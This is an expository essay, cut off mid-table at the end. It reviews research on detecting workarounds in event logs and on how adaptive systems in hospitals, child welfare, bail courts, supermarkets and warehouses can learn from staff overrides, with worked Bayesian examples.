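Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, in *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, used this method at a large Dutch hospital. They started with 51 workarounds that they had already found by observing and interviewing staff at five other healthcare organisations. With a team from the hospital, they chose eight that might also occur there and worked out what sign each would leave in the data. One concerned screening for malnutrition, which nurses were supposed to do after admitting a patient. The log for this process had 169,384 events from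 33,613 cases, including these three:

| Case | Date | Time | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60933 | 13 September 2019 | 15:39 | Arrival |
| 60933 | 13 September 2019 | 15:48 | Screening |
| 60933 | 13 September 2019 | 18:24 | Admission |

The program searched for cases in which the screening came after the patient's arrival but before admission, and this case matched. Every step was present, so a check for missing steps would not have flagged it.

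The researchers had to ask the nurses why it happened. Staff at the outpatient clinic or the preoperative appointment were screening patients early, which saved the ward nurses time. Beerepoot and colleagues saw no obvious drawback and suggested that the hospital might adopt the practice officially.

Besides the order of events, a program can check timing, the values staff enter, and who does what. If two nurses have to check a drug, for example, it can search for cases in which the same nurse entered both checks. It could also use timing to find some uses of taped barcodes. A nurse who appears to scan the wristbands of six patients in different rooms within 30 seconds has almost certainly scanned copies. But if she scans each copy just before she gives that patient the drug, the timing will look normal.

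These searches work only if someone already knows what the workaround looks like. To find new workarounds, a program can look for cases that differ sharply from the rest. Suppose nurses on a ward usually record a blood pressure four minutes after taking it, with a standard deviation of three minutes. A reading recorded an hour after it was taken is nearly 19 standard deviations from the average, so it would be near the top of a list for an expert to examine. The nurse may have written the figures on paper and typed them in at the end of the round, or been called to an emergency.

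A serious weakness of looking for unusual cases is that it can miss common workarounds. Van der Veen and colleagues' observers saw workarounds in almost two thirds of drug administrations. In a log from such a ward, a nurse who follows the procedure might look unusual.

A more elaborate approach is to train a neural network to recognise workarounds. Weinzierl, Wolf and colleagues tried this on three public event logs in *Detecting Workarounds in Business Processes* (2020) and on four logs from real organisations in *Detecting temporal workarounds in business processes* (2022). In both studies the method worked best on processes with little variation and many different activities. Hospital care has many different activities but varies greatly from patient to patient, so it is a difficult setting for such a tool.

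As Beerepoot and colleagues point out, the deviations in the 2020 test were artificial ones that the researchers had added to the data. The test therefore measured how well the network finds the workarounds its makers thought of. Measuring its accuracy on real workarounds would be much harder, because researchers would have to watch staff at work to compile a reliable list of those that occurred. Beerepoot and colleagues' own study shows that several real workarounds leave recognisable signs, but it does not show what share of real workarounds a program would catch.

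Every method also needs an accurate account of the prescribed procedure or of normal work. Beerepoot and colleagues had the hospital's official handbook. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023), a study of a smaller company, reports that incomplete descriptions of the official process made workarounds harder to find, and that people still had to interpret what the software found.

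### What no log shows

Some faults leave nothing for staff to override. If a software upgrade accidentally disables an alert, doctors see no message and the log shows no overrides, just as it would if no patient had needed a warning. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that an alert's failure to appear is particularly hard to detect. A deployer that relies on overrides and complaints will therefore tend to find alerts that appear too often but miss those that have stopped.

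Logs also don't record work that happens outside the software, such as the Australian nurses' checks from the doorway, or disagreement that staff keep to themselves, as in the Polish job centres.

Even a clear trace of a workaround rarely shows why someone used it. Two nurses may record their patients' blood pressures an hour late, one because the only computer was in use and the other because she forgot to take the measurements and made them up. Their log entries can be identical. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to watch the work or ask the nurses.

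## When staff are right to deviate and when they are wrong

If a hospital asks a nurse why she entered a reading late, it learns her reason but still has to judge whether she was right. The doctor who rejected a beta blocker alert because the patient was already taking carvedilol knew something the alert's rule didn't account for. The nurse who scanned one packet four times had no such knowledge and was only saving time.

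Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave names to this difference in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, a study of packers in Alibaba's warehouses. Workers make information deviations because they know something relevant that the system does not, and complexity deviations because they are unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction exactly, or misjudge it. Complexity deviations may show that an instruction is too hard to follow, but they are poor evidence that following it would have turned out badly.

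Some deviations fit more than one category, as when a clerk knows something true about a client but gives it far too much weight. A deployer who has only a log therefore has to estimate how likely it is that the system was wrong when someone overrode it.

### How much an override proves

Bayes' rule gives this probability from three quantities. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the system is wrong, *h* the share of its errors that staff override, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they override. The chance that the system was wrong, given an override, is then

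*eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

Suppose a hypothetical system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Attentive staff override 60 percent of its errors and 5 percent of its correct outputs. Overloaded staff also override 60 percent of its errors, but they override 30 percent of its correct outputs, perhaps because they dismiss many alerts without reading them.

| | Attentive staff | Overloaded staff |
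|---|---|---|
| Errors overridden | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 45 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Override rate | 10.5% | 33% |
| Chance that the system was wrong, given an override | 57% | 18% |

The override rate triples even though the system has not become worse. A deployer that saw only the rate might repair the software when it should reduce the workload.

The odds that an output is wrong are 1 to 9 before anyone reacts to it. An override multiplies these odds by *h*/*f*, which is 12 for the attentive staff and 2 for the overloaded staff. If the ratio is 1, an override gives no information about whether the output is wrong. If it is below 1, staff are more likely to override a correct output than a wrong one, so an override is evidence that the system was right.

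A larger share of overrides can also be wrong simply because the system has improved. If its error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and the attentive staff behave as before, the chance that an override is justified drops from 57 to 11 percent.

Deployers rarely know *h* or *f*, because they would first have to know which outputs were wrong. Researchers have occasionally estimated something close to them.

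### Call screeners and a faulty risk score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided one opportunity to examine when staff are right to deviate. Call screeners at the child welfare hotline decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a report of abuse or neglect (called "screening in" the case). In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used hundreds of items of government data to produce a risk score from 1 to 20, reflecting the chance that the authorities would remove a child from the home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

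Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. They used 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out cases in which the law required an investigation.

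The tool influenced which cases screeners investigated. They investigated about 45 percent of cases both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they chose more of the high-scoring ones. They also followed the tool less often when it was wrong, investigating 66 percent of all cases it marked as mandatory but only 57 percent of those it marked by mistake.

The difference was larger when the fault made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. Social workers' later findings support these choices. After investigating, they opened a case for services in more than half of the cases with underestimated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others. Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

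These figures give a rough idea of *h*/*f*. Screeners turned down 43 percent of the wrongly marked mandatory cases and 34 percent of all mandatory cases, so the ratio was somewhat above 1.3. For scores that were too low, it was about 2. A single decision against the score was therefore weak evidence that the score was faulty, although hundreds of them together made a clear pattern. A screener who turned down a correctly scored case had not necessarily made a mistake, because she was also supposed to consider other things, such as whether the county had recently investigated the family.

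De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest reasons the screeners did so well. The screeners heard the call itself and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool had read them as zeros. They had also done the job before there was a score. The tool didn't show its inputs, which may have kept the fault hidden but may also have encouraged screeners to check the records themselves. Staff who join after a tool is introduced may not develop the same habits.

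The screeners may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If Allegheny's screeners did the same, they may have judged cases with mid-range scores from the call and the records. That would still have protected children from the fault, but the county would not have learned from it that the tool was broken.

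### Store employees after a stockout

Supermarket employees also have information that their ordering software lacks, because they talk to customers. An earlier study by van Donselaar and colleagues found that employees' changes to automated orders could improve results. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines a type of change that is often unwise, even though it usually looks sensible to the employee making it.

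Suppose a store stocks ten lasagnes and sells the last one at midday. The sales record shows ten, but the store might have sold 20 with more stock. Good ordering software estimates the lost sales from how fast the lasagnes were selling and proposes a larger order. An employee who sees that the store sold ten may think the proposal excessive and reduce it. The mistake of treating sales limited by stock as the total demand is called censorship bias.

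The study covers an upmarket European chain that had used automated ordering for more than three years. The first set of data has 20,787 decisions about packaged meat and ready-made meals at three stores over 12 weeks. In 11,343 of these, the software proposed an order, which an employee could accept or change:

| Employee's decision | No stockout in the past week | Stockout in the past week |
|---|---|---|
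| Accepted the proposal | 7,423 | 1,502 |
| Ordered less | 1,370 (14.6%) | 410 (20.7%) |
| Ordered more | 568 (6.1%) | 70 (3.5%) |

Employees were thus more likely to cut an order just after the product had run out, when one might expect them to order extra. Some of the difference could be due to the kinds of product that run out, or to anchoring, that is, judging a proposal against the size of past orders. The researchers therefore used a recursive bivariate probit model, which estimates two equations together. One predicts whether the employee cuts the order, and the other whether the product then runs out. The model allows for unrecorded factors that affect both, such as an employee's hunch about demand.

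After these adjustments, a recent stockout raised the chance of a cut by 1.9 percentage points, or about a fifth. Anchoring influenced cuts more strongly. But when an employee cut an order, the predicted chance of a new stockout was 37 percent if the product had recently run out and 15 percent if it had not.

The gap between 37 and 15 percent overstates the harm done by the bias. In the model, most of the gap arises because a product that has just run out is likely to run out again whatever anyone orders. A smaller part comes from the combination of a recent stockout and a cut. The model also relies on variables that affect stockouts only through their effect on cuts. The researchers included hot weather and price among these, which is questionable because both could easily change how much customers buy. Their other models, which make different assumptions, gave the same general result.

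They then simulated a rule that would block any cut to a product that had run out in the past seven days. For this they used data from two other stores a year later, where employees had cut 842 orders and 154 of the cuts preceded a stockout. They counted a block as right if the shelf had in fact gone empty before the next delivery could arrive, and compared the rule with two cruder ones:

| Rule | Cuts blocked | Blocks that were right | Share right |
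|---|---|---|---|
| Block cuts after a recent stockout | 128 | 51 | 40% |
| Block cuts smaller than average | 549 | 111 | 20% |
| Block cuts larger than average | 293 | 43 | 15% |

A block chosen at random would have been right 18 percent of the time, so a recent stockout is a useful warning sign. The researchers estimate that the first rule's extra profit was about four times the cost of holding the extra stock. But 77 of the 128 cuts that would have been blocked did no visible harm and saved some stock. Some of those employees may have known that demand was about to fall. The researchers suggest that the software could warn employees instead of blocking them, which would let the better-informed cuts go ahead.

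The simulation assumes that employees would otherwise behave as before. In a real store, an employee might respond to a blocked cut by cutting the next day's order further or finding a way around the rule.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The lost lasagne sales illustrate a broader difficulty, which is that an organisation sees the results of the action it took but not what would have followed from the alternative. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this for bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant may go home before trial. A court can learn whether a released defendant comes back for the hearing, but not whether a detained one would have.

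Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge releases 80 of them and detains 20. Eight of the 80 miss a court date or commit a new offence, a rate of 10 percent. If none of the 20 detained defendants would have done either, the algorithm's rate would have been 8 percent, better than the judge's. If all 20 would have, it would have been 28 percent. The court's records are consistent with both rates because they don't show how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

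The results for similar defendants who were released may not fill the gap, because the judge may have detained those 20 for a reason that is not in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, when decision-makers have such private information, researchers may only be able to narrow the answer to a range unless they make further assumptions.

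A court will eventually find out what happened after a judge overrides an algorithm to release someone, but not what would have happened if she overrides it to detain someone, because detention prevents the outcome that could have proved her wrong. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out the same gap in child welfare, where foster placements can be observed only among the families an agency investigates. The evidence from Allegheny's social workers therefore provides little information about the cases that screeners turned down.

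### Bail judges who override an algorithm

The strongest evidence against overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which avoids this problem. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's algorithm added up points for factors such as age and previous arrests, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain. By law, they were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

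A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient, even if she would rank defendants' risk the same way. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the city had instead released the 85 percent with the lowest risk scores.

Answering this requires the misconduct rate of a whole group, including members whom judges detained. The researchers could estimate it because the court's shift system assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so judges working the same type of shift saw a similar mix of people. For example, in a group with low risk scores, judges who release 80 percent might see misconduct in 12 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent might see it in 13 percent. Extending the line to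 a judge who releases everyone would give an estimate of 14 percent for the whole group. The researchers repeated the calculation for different cut-off scores to find out how the algorithm would have done at each release rate.

Random assignment allowed the researchers to estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about 6 points. Without it, they could only have said that the share was between 0 and 98 percent. The figure was still 87 percent when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient real judge and assumed the best case for the rest.

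On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of judges (with a standard error of 14 points) did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The misconduct rate was 15.9 percent among the defendants the judges released, but would have been an estimated 14.7 percent if they had released everyone.

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individuals were too uncertain to identify these judges reliably, so Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into two groups. The less skilled group contained judges with at least a 90 percent estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm. The more skilled group contained everyone else, probably including some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm.

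The more skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts it used in much the same way. The researchers then trained a model for each group to imitate its decisions using only those facts. The more skilled judges made better decisions than their model and the less skilled judges made worse ones than theirs, so using other information helped the first group and hurt the second.

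The less skilled judges set money bail more often and were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which was a good indicator of risk. After hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer people for several shifts. The more skilled judges did not. They used conditions such as drug treatment and supervision more, and in a survey they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances. The less skilled judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. Former police officers were less likely to be in the more skilled group, while years of experience made no detectable difference.

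These comparisons are only suggestive, but they show why the division into information and complexity deviations is incomplete. The less skilled judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but much of it was irrelevant, or they weighed it badly.

Most judges still did worse when the researchers allowed for other goals the judges might have had, by counting only missed court dates or only new arrests, or by weighting each offence by its cost to society. Money bail complicates the comparison more. The study counts a defendant who cannot pay as detained, so some of the "releases" depended on who had money, and the less skilled judges did particularly badly when they set bail. Some of what looks like poor prediction may therefore come from the use of money bail, which is a poor tool.

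The judges also had little chance to learn anything useful. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, had the call and the full records. A bail judge who could question defendants at length might do better, though she might also react to more irrelevant details.

The two studies also measured success differently. Screeners in Allegheny did well if their decisions matched what the tool would have recommended with correct inputs, whereas the bail judges had to improve on a working tool. Staff may therefore be good at limiting the damage from a broken system and still make results worse when they override one that works.

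Research in other fields mostly supports caution about overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) note in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* that algorithmic assistants have repeatedly failed to improve human decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite research that found that hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires. But they also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients did, possibly because they knew when the guidelines did not apply.

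Fewer overrides do not necessarily mean better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before facing re-election, but defendants' misconduct rates barely changed.

### What makes a deviation stronger evidence

An override is stronger evidence of an error when a colleague independently makes the same one. If two of the attentive staff in the invented example separately override the same output, the chance that it is wrong rises from 10 percent to 94 percent. For two overloaded staff, it rises only to 31 percent, because each of their overrides is weak evidence.

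The calculation assumes that the two make their mistakes independently, which is not true of two nurses who learned the same custom on the same ward. Even people who have never met may share a bias. For example, supermarket employees in different cities can each mistake low sales for low demand. Agreement between offices is better evidence than agreement within one, but it does not rule out a shared misunderstanding.

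Often only one person handles each case, so agreement among staff can't be observed directly. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed a way to estimate it from records of these single decisions and tried it on child welfare calls. They trained a model to predict what screeners would decide, then checked whose past decisions its confident predictions depended on. If a prediction depended on the decisions of many screeners, they inferred that screeners generally agreed about that kind of case, whereas one that depended on only one or two screeners might just reflect personal habits.

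The researchers found cases that screeners consistently treated as high-risk although a model trained to predict removal from the home did not. This makes sense because a child may need help without needing to leave home. The method is especially useful where selective labels leave no outcomes at all for a certain kind of call. If every screener turns down such calls, their agreement is the only evidence available. The researchers warn that this agreement could come from a shared prejudice, which can't be detected from the data alone.

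A stated reason helps distinguish justified overrides from mistaken ones if someone can check it. Suppose the overloaded staff name a relevant fact missing from the system in 40 percent of their justified overrides and 5 percent of their mistaken ones. An override with such a reason then has a 64 percent chance of being justified, up from 18 percent. "On carvedilol" is such a reason because anyone can compare it with the patient's record, whereas a doctor could choose "Physician approved override" whether the alert was right or wrong.

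Mistaken reasons are useful too. If a supermarket employee reduces an order and writes "we only sold ten last week", the store can see where the reasoning went wrong and respond by displaying the hours when the shelf was empty. The reduced order alone would not reveal the mistake.

Later outcomes are the most direct evidence, but a single outcome proves little. If a judge releases a defendant with a 15 percent risk of misconduct, he may offend even though releasing him was reasonable. Outcomes become informative when a deployer has many of them and can compare them fairly, for example with those of colleagues who receive similar cases by rota. They can then show whose overrides deserve the most weight. In the bail study, a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped to predict her results in the second half, but how often she overrode the algorithm did not indicate whether she was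 good at overriding it.

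## How an adaptive system learns from deviations

Deciding whose overrides to trust matters only if the system changes as a result. To change, an adaptive system needs a rule for turning what staff did into changes in its own behaviour. Some rules use the reason staff deviated, while others use only a record that they did, which is easier to collect but makes the system more likely to learn the wrong lesson. Researchers have tried both kinds in supermarkets, warehouses and hospitals.

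### Finding what the software left out

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) looks for the reasons store managers changed the orders that software proposed. It uses order, shipment and till records for 19,417 combinations of product and store at five supermarkets of one chain. Managers consistently brought some orders forward from peak days to quieter ones.

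Suppose the software proposes 20 cases for Wednesday and 60 for Friday, when the store is busiest. The manager moves 20 of Friday's cases to Wednesday, so her staff unpack 40 on each day. The store keeps those 20 cases for two extra days, but her staff no longer have to fill shelves on Friday while customers queue at the tills. The change looks wasteful if one counts only the cost of holding stock.

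The researchers then used regression to find which products managers treated this way. Whether they did depended on case size relative to average demand, shelf space, product variety, how uncertain demand was, and errors in the software's seasonal pattern. The researchers concluded that managers were allowing for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from having goods on the shelf more often, both of which the software ignored.

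The researchers used the managers' behaviour to build a method for adjusting the software's orders. The method draws on an old idea in management research, that experienced managers decide well on average but inconsistently. A formula fitted to their decisions follows their average decision without the inconsistency. The adjusted orders spread the handling work more evenly than the managers' own orders did, with a similar amount of stock.

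This counts as a response because the researchers identified a reason and fixed the fault. But they inferred the reason from a statistical pattern that other motives might also produce. They point out that managers may depart from the software's orders because their incentives differ from the software's objective. For example, a manager whose bonus depended on full shelves might order early whether or not it helped the chain.

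A fitted formula also keeps any mistake that most managers share, because averaging removes only the odd choices of individual managers. If researchers fitted one to the managers' decisions in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, it would probably cut orders for products that had just run out.

### Changing the instruction before workers do

A system can also learn to predict deviations without being given a reason for each one. At Alibaba's warehouses, software designed to minimize wasted space told packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, typically by taking a larger box. Switching boxes increased packing time, presumably because packers often tried the smaller box first.

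*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* tested packing software that used a machine-learning model to predict which orders were likely to make a packer change boxes. The software prescribed a larger box for those orders from the start (Miller, 2020, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*). The experiment randomly assigned orders to the old or new software and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in August and September 2018.

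Among packages the model picked out, the share that packers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. (An abstract on Northwestern University's page for the paper gives 30.1 and 24.5 percent, but the journal and the accepted manuscript's record both give 29.5 and 23.8.) Miller reports an estimated saving of more than $2.6 million a year, although Alibaba might have to spend more on boxes.

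Switching fell partly because of how it is defined. If a packer was going to take the large box anyway and the software now prescribes it, her choice is the same but no longer counts as a deviation. Packing time is better evidence, because new instructions can't reduce it unless packers actually work faster.

This kind of model needs only a history of switches, so it may not distinguish a packer who knew that an item needed more room from one who could not work out the prescribed arrangement. Sun and colleagues had studied both kinds of deviation before they changed the software, so they knew roughly what problem they were solving. A company that copied only the prediction step would not know whether a clearer packing diagram would have worked as well and used less cardboard.

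Repeated updates could also keep increasing box sizes. If some packers habitually take a box one size larger than prescribed, a model retrained on their choices might prescribe that size, and the packers might then go up another. The two-week experiment could not show whether this would happen. In a warehouse, oversized boxes waste cardboard and space in delivery vans, but a similar mistake could do more harm in a hospital that adapts its warnings to what doctors usually do.

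### Hiding alerts that doctors are likely to reject

In 2020, two groups of researchers published models that predicted how doctors would respond to alerts, so that software could hide the ones they would probably reject. The researchers aimed to reduce alert fatigue and hoped doctors would then pay more attention to the remaining alerts.

In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) trained five models to predict whether doctors would reject an alert, using 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. The best model, a neural network, had an area under the curve of 0.94. Its inputs were mainly codes for the diagnosis, drug, department and doctor. They proposed that the hospital hide an alert, or show it without interrupting the doctor, when the model predicted rejection, and tell each doctor about all the alerts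 in a weekly email. They did not put the model to use.

The model learned to predict how the doctor would respond to an alert, not whether the alert was correct. Because its inputs identified which of 227 doctors had written the prescription, it could learn who tended to reject alerts. It might then suppress a warning for a careless doctor but show it to a careful one treating an identical patient. The weekly email could also arrive after the patient had started taking the wrong drug.

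Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, tried such a model at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, on shingles vaccination reminders that appeared at the side of the screen. Staff responded in some way to 16 percent of the reminders and ordered the vaccine in response to 5 percent. Individual response rates ranged from 0 to 92 percent, and the model relied most heavily on each person's past responses.

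Each day, the program added the previous day's data and retrained the model. It then scored the next day's appointments and hid the reminder for any that scored below a threshold intended to remove half the reminders. In a test on past data, staff had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 lowest-scoring reminders, so hiding them seemed to do little harm.

In the six-week pilot, the hospital switched the model on and off in alternate weeks. The model hid 15,425 of 35,315 potential reminders (43.7 percent). Staff ordered an average of 326 vaccines a week with the model on and 331 with it off. The difference was not statistically significant. But there were only three weeks of each kind, and orders varied a good deal between the weeks with the model on, so the pilot could easily have missed a 10 percent fall in vaccinations.

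The researchers also used a doubtful standard of success. They considered it safe to hide a reminder if the doctor would have ignored it, but an ignored reminder may still have been correct. Under this standard, the first reminders to disappear are those for patients whose doctors seldom vaccinate. A reminder does little good if the doctor always ignores it, but hiding it also removes a sign that these patients may need another prompt, such as a letter or a call from a nurse.

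Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how staff would have responded to the hidden reminders. This is another case of selective labels, and daily retraining can make it worse. If the program records a hidden reminder as one the doctor ignored, her response rate drops and the model hides more of her reminders. If the program leaves hidden reminders out, it collects the least data on the doctors whose reminders it hides most. Turning the model off for some weeks helped because doctors saw the reminders again. A permanent version could get the same information by showing a small random share of the reminders it would otherwise hide.

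*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on such methods. Models that hide alerts, however, have shown promise only at single sites.

Researchers at Vanderbilt used a similar prediction to repair alerts instead of hiding them. According to VUMC News, Siru Liu trained a model on two years of data to predict when staff would dismiss an alert. She then analysed which patient characteristics drove the predictions and used them to suggest changes to the alerts' rules. For example, if staff nearly always dismissed a screening reminder for dying patients, experts could consider excluding those patients from the reminder for every doctor. The model also revealed alerts that staff dismissed because of problems further along in the work (Medical Xpress, 2024), which rewriting the alerts would not fix.

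An adaptive system can sometimes look for the fault directly. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study, searches for false allergy warnings using evidence that the patient tolerates the drug. That evidence doesn't depend on whether a doctor habitually dismisses allergy warnings, so a warning removed because of it disappears for all doctors, careful or careless.

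### Treating an override as a preference

When a doctor rejects a recommendation and does something else, she shows which of the two actions she thinks is better. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose training clinical AI on these choices. Developers of language models use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score.

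The main example is a 67-year-old patient with heart failure. The AI recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces the risk of hospitalisation for heart failure by about 26 percent. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts the recommendation. A nurse practitioner two years out of training has never started a patient on the drug, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts out of habit, as she accepts 95 percent of recommendations. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, but only the experienced doctor assessed whether it suited the patient.

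Singh and colleagues therefore make the weight of a choice depend on the clinician's skill. In their model, the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative *a* to the recommendation *r* is

σ(β(κ) × [*R*(*s*, *a*, *c*) − *R*(*s*, *r*, *c*)])

*R* is the value of an action, given the patient's condition *s* and the clinician's payment contract *c*. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) turns the difference in value into a probability. The clinician's skill in this area of medicine, κ, runs from 0 to 1, and β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ determines how reliably the clinician picks the better action.

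Suppose β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 2, and the alternative is worth one point more than the recommendation. A clinician with a skill of 0.9 will choose the alternative 91 percent of the time, and one with a skill of 0.2 will choose it 71 percent of the time. The skilled clinician's override is therefore stronger evidence that the recommendation was wrong, as the attentive staff's override was in the earlier example.

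The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a system drops a correct recommendation because too few clinicians have the skill to carry it out. If 35 of 50 clinicians refer the patient because they lack confidence, and the 15 skilled ones start the drug, an unweighted count would favour referral. Counting each choice in proportion to β gives the skilled group a total weight of 34.5 and the rest 31.5, which narrowly favours the drug. If β₁ were 1 instead of 2, the totals would be 21 and 24.5, and the system would learn to recommend referral. The protection depends on values that someone has to choose or estimate, and the paper does not supply them.

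Skill is only one of the reasons for an override. Singh and colleagues distinguish five, each of which should change a different part of the system:

| Reason for the override | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the clinician knows something missing from the data | The patient has said that she is not taking her tablets | The patient information it uses |
| Judgment: the clinician disagrees on the same facts | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The reward model |
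| Workflow: the clinician agrees but cannot act now | There is no time to counsel the patient during the visit | Neither model |
| Protocol: a local rule takes priority | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its information about local rules |
| Capability: the clinician lacks skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug | Its estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the help it offers |

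Context overrides resemble information deviations, and capability overrides are one kind of complexity deviation. Clinicians rarely say which type an override is, so the system would have to infer it from what they did instead, their past overrides, their colleagues' choices and any reason they gave. Singh and colleagues want the classifier to give a probability for each type, because many overrides will fit several.

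Excluding workflow overrides from training makes sense if the aim is to learn which treatment is best. But a hospital that discarded them entirely would lose the information that workarounds often provide about obstacles. Singh and colleagues recommend tracking how many occur, since a high number suggests that the recommendations are impractical in daily work.

The system also has to estimate each clinician's skill, which it does by checking how well the current reward model predicts the clinician's choices. It then uses the skill estimates to update the reward model, and repeats the two steps. This is circular, because clinicians who agree with the model count as skilled, and their choices then confirm the model. The clinician who accepts nearly everything could look very capable, at least until the system has data on how her patients fared.

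Their main safeguard is to keep patients' outcomes out of this loop and use them as a separate check. If the actions the finished model rates highest are associated with worse outcomes in data it was not trained on, the developers reject it and start again. The check depends on separating a treatment's effect from differences between patients. For example, patients sent to a cardiologist may do worse because they were sicker to begin with. Some outcomes will also be missing because patients change insurers or get treatment elsewhere.

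Singh and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. If skilled clinicians share a bad habit, the method spreads it faster because it gives their choices more weight. The method also has no fairness constraint, so it could learn from overrides that treat minority patients differently without a medical reason. They say developers must add such a constraint before using the method at scale.

Hidden reminders are also part of what Singh and colleagues call the no-self-correction problem. Suppose clinicians in an organisation have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. They override recommendations to refer, so the system makes fewer of them. Patients who need a referral then get worse, but nobody can accept or override a recommendation that no longer appears. The override rate is low and the model seems stable. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing back low-ranked recommendations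 and comparing the system's advice with medical guidelines.

Including the payment contract in *R* is also questionable. It helps explain why clinicians behave differently, but the best action in the model can then change with how the organisation is paid, even if the patient's condition is the same. Singh and colleagues argue that the method works best under contracts that pay for good outcomes. They say that under contracts that pay for each visit, the method could learn to fit the organisation's practice better than its patients' needs.

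They report no test on real data. The framework came out of work on a single live system, and they say validation is under way. They are also affiliated with a company, Altitude. That is a reason to wait for independent results before accepting the claim that overrides are the most valuable data such a system produces, though it does not make the reasoning wrong.

### Keeping decisions as precedents

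A system can also learn from staff without retraining its model. In *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) proposed storing each decision as a record that a language model can use later. When a new case arrives, the program finds up to five similar past cases and gives the model their questions and answers. If these don't provide enough information for an answer, the model is supposed to abstain.

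At first the system only observes. It compares its answers with people's final decisions and keeps a running rate of agreement, which can give recent cases more weight. Once it has made at least 30 comparisons and agreement exceeds 70 percent, it starts showing people its answer when theirs differs, and they can revise theirs or keep it. Above 80 percent, it makes decisions itself and asks a person only when it abstains. If agreement falls below 55 percent, it goes back to observing.

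Mazzoni and Failla tested this on 2,000 artificial customer-support tickets spread over four quarters, with three simulated people: a chief executive who was always right, an expert in one subject, and an intern who relied on outdated answers. In each of the last three quarters, either 10 or 40 percent of the tickets repeated earlier questions whose correct answers had changed. The comparison system also looked up past answers and could abstain, but it did not have to earn the authority to act on its own answers.

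| Final answers that were wrong | 10% of tickets changed | 40% of tickets changed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 11.5% | 17.2% |
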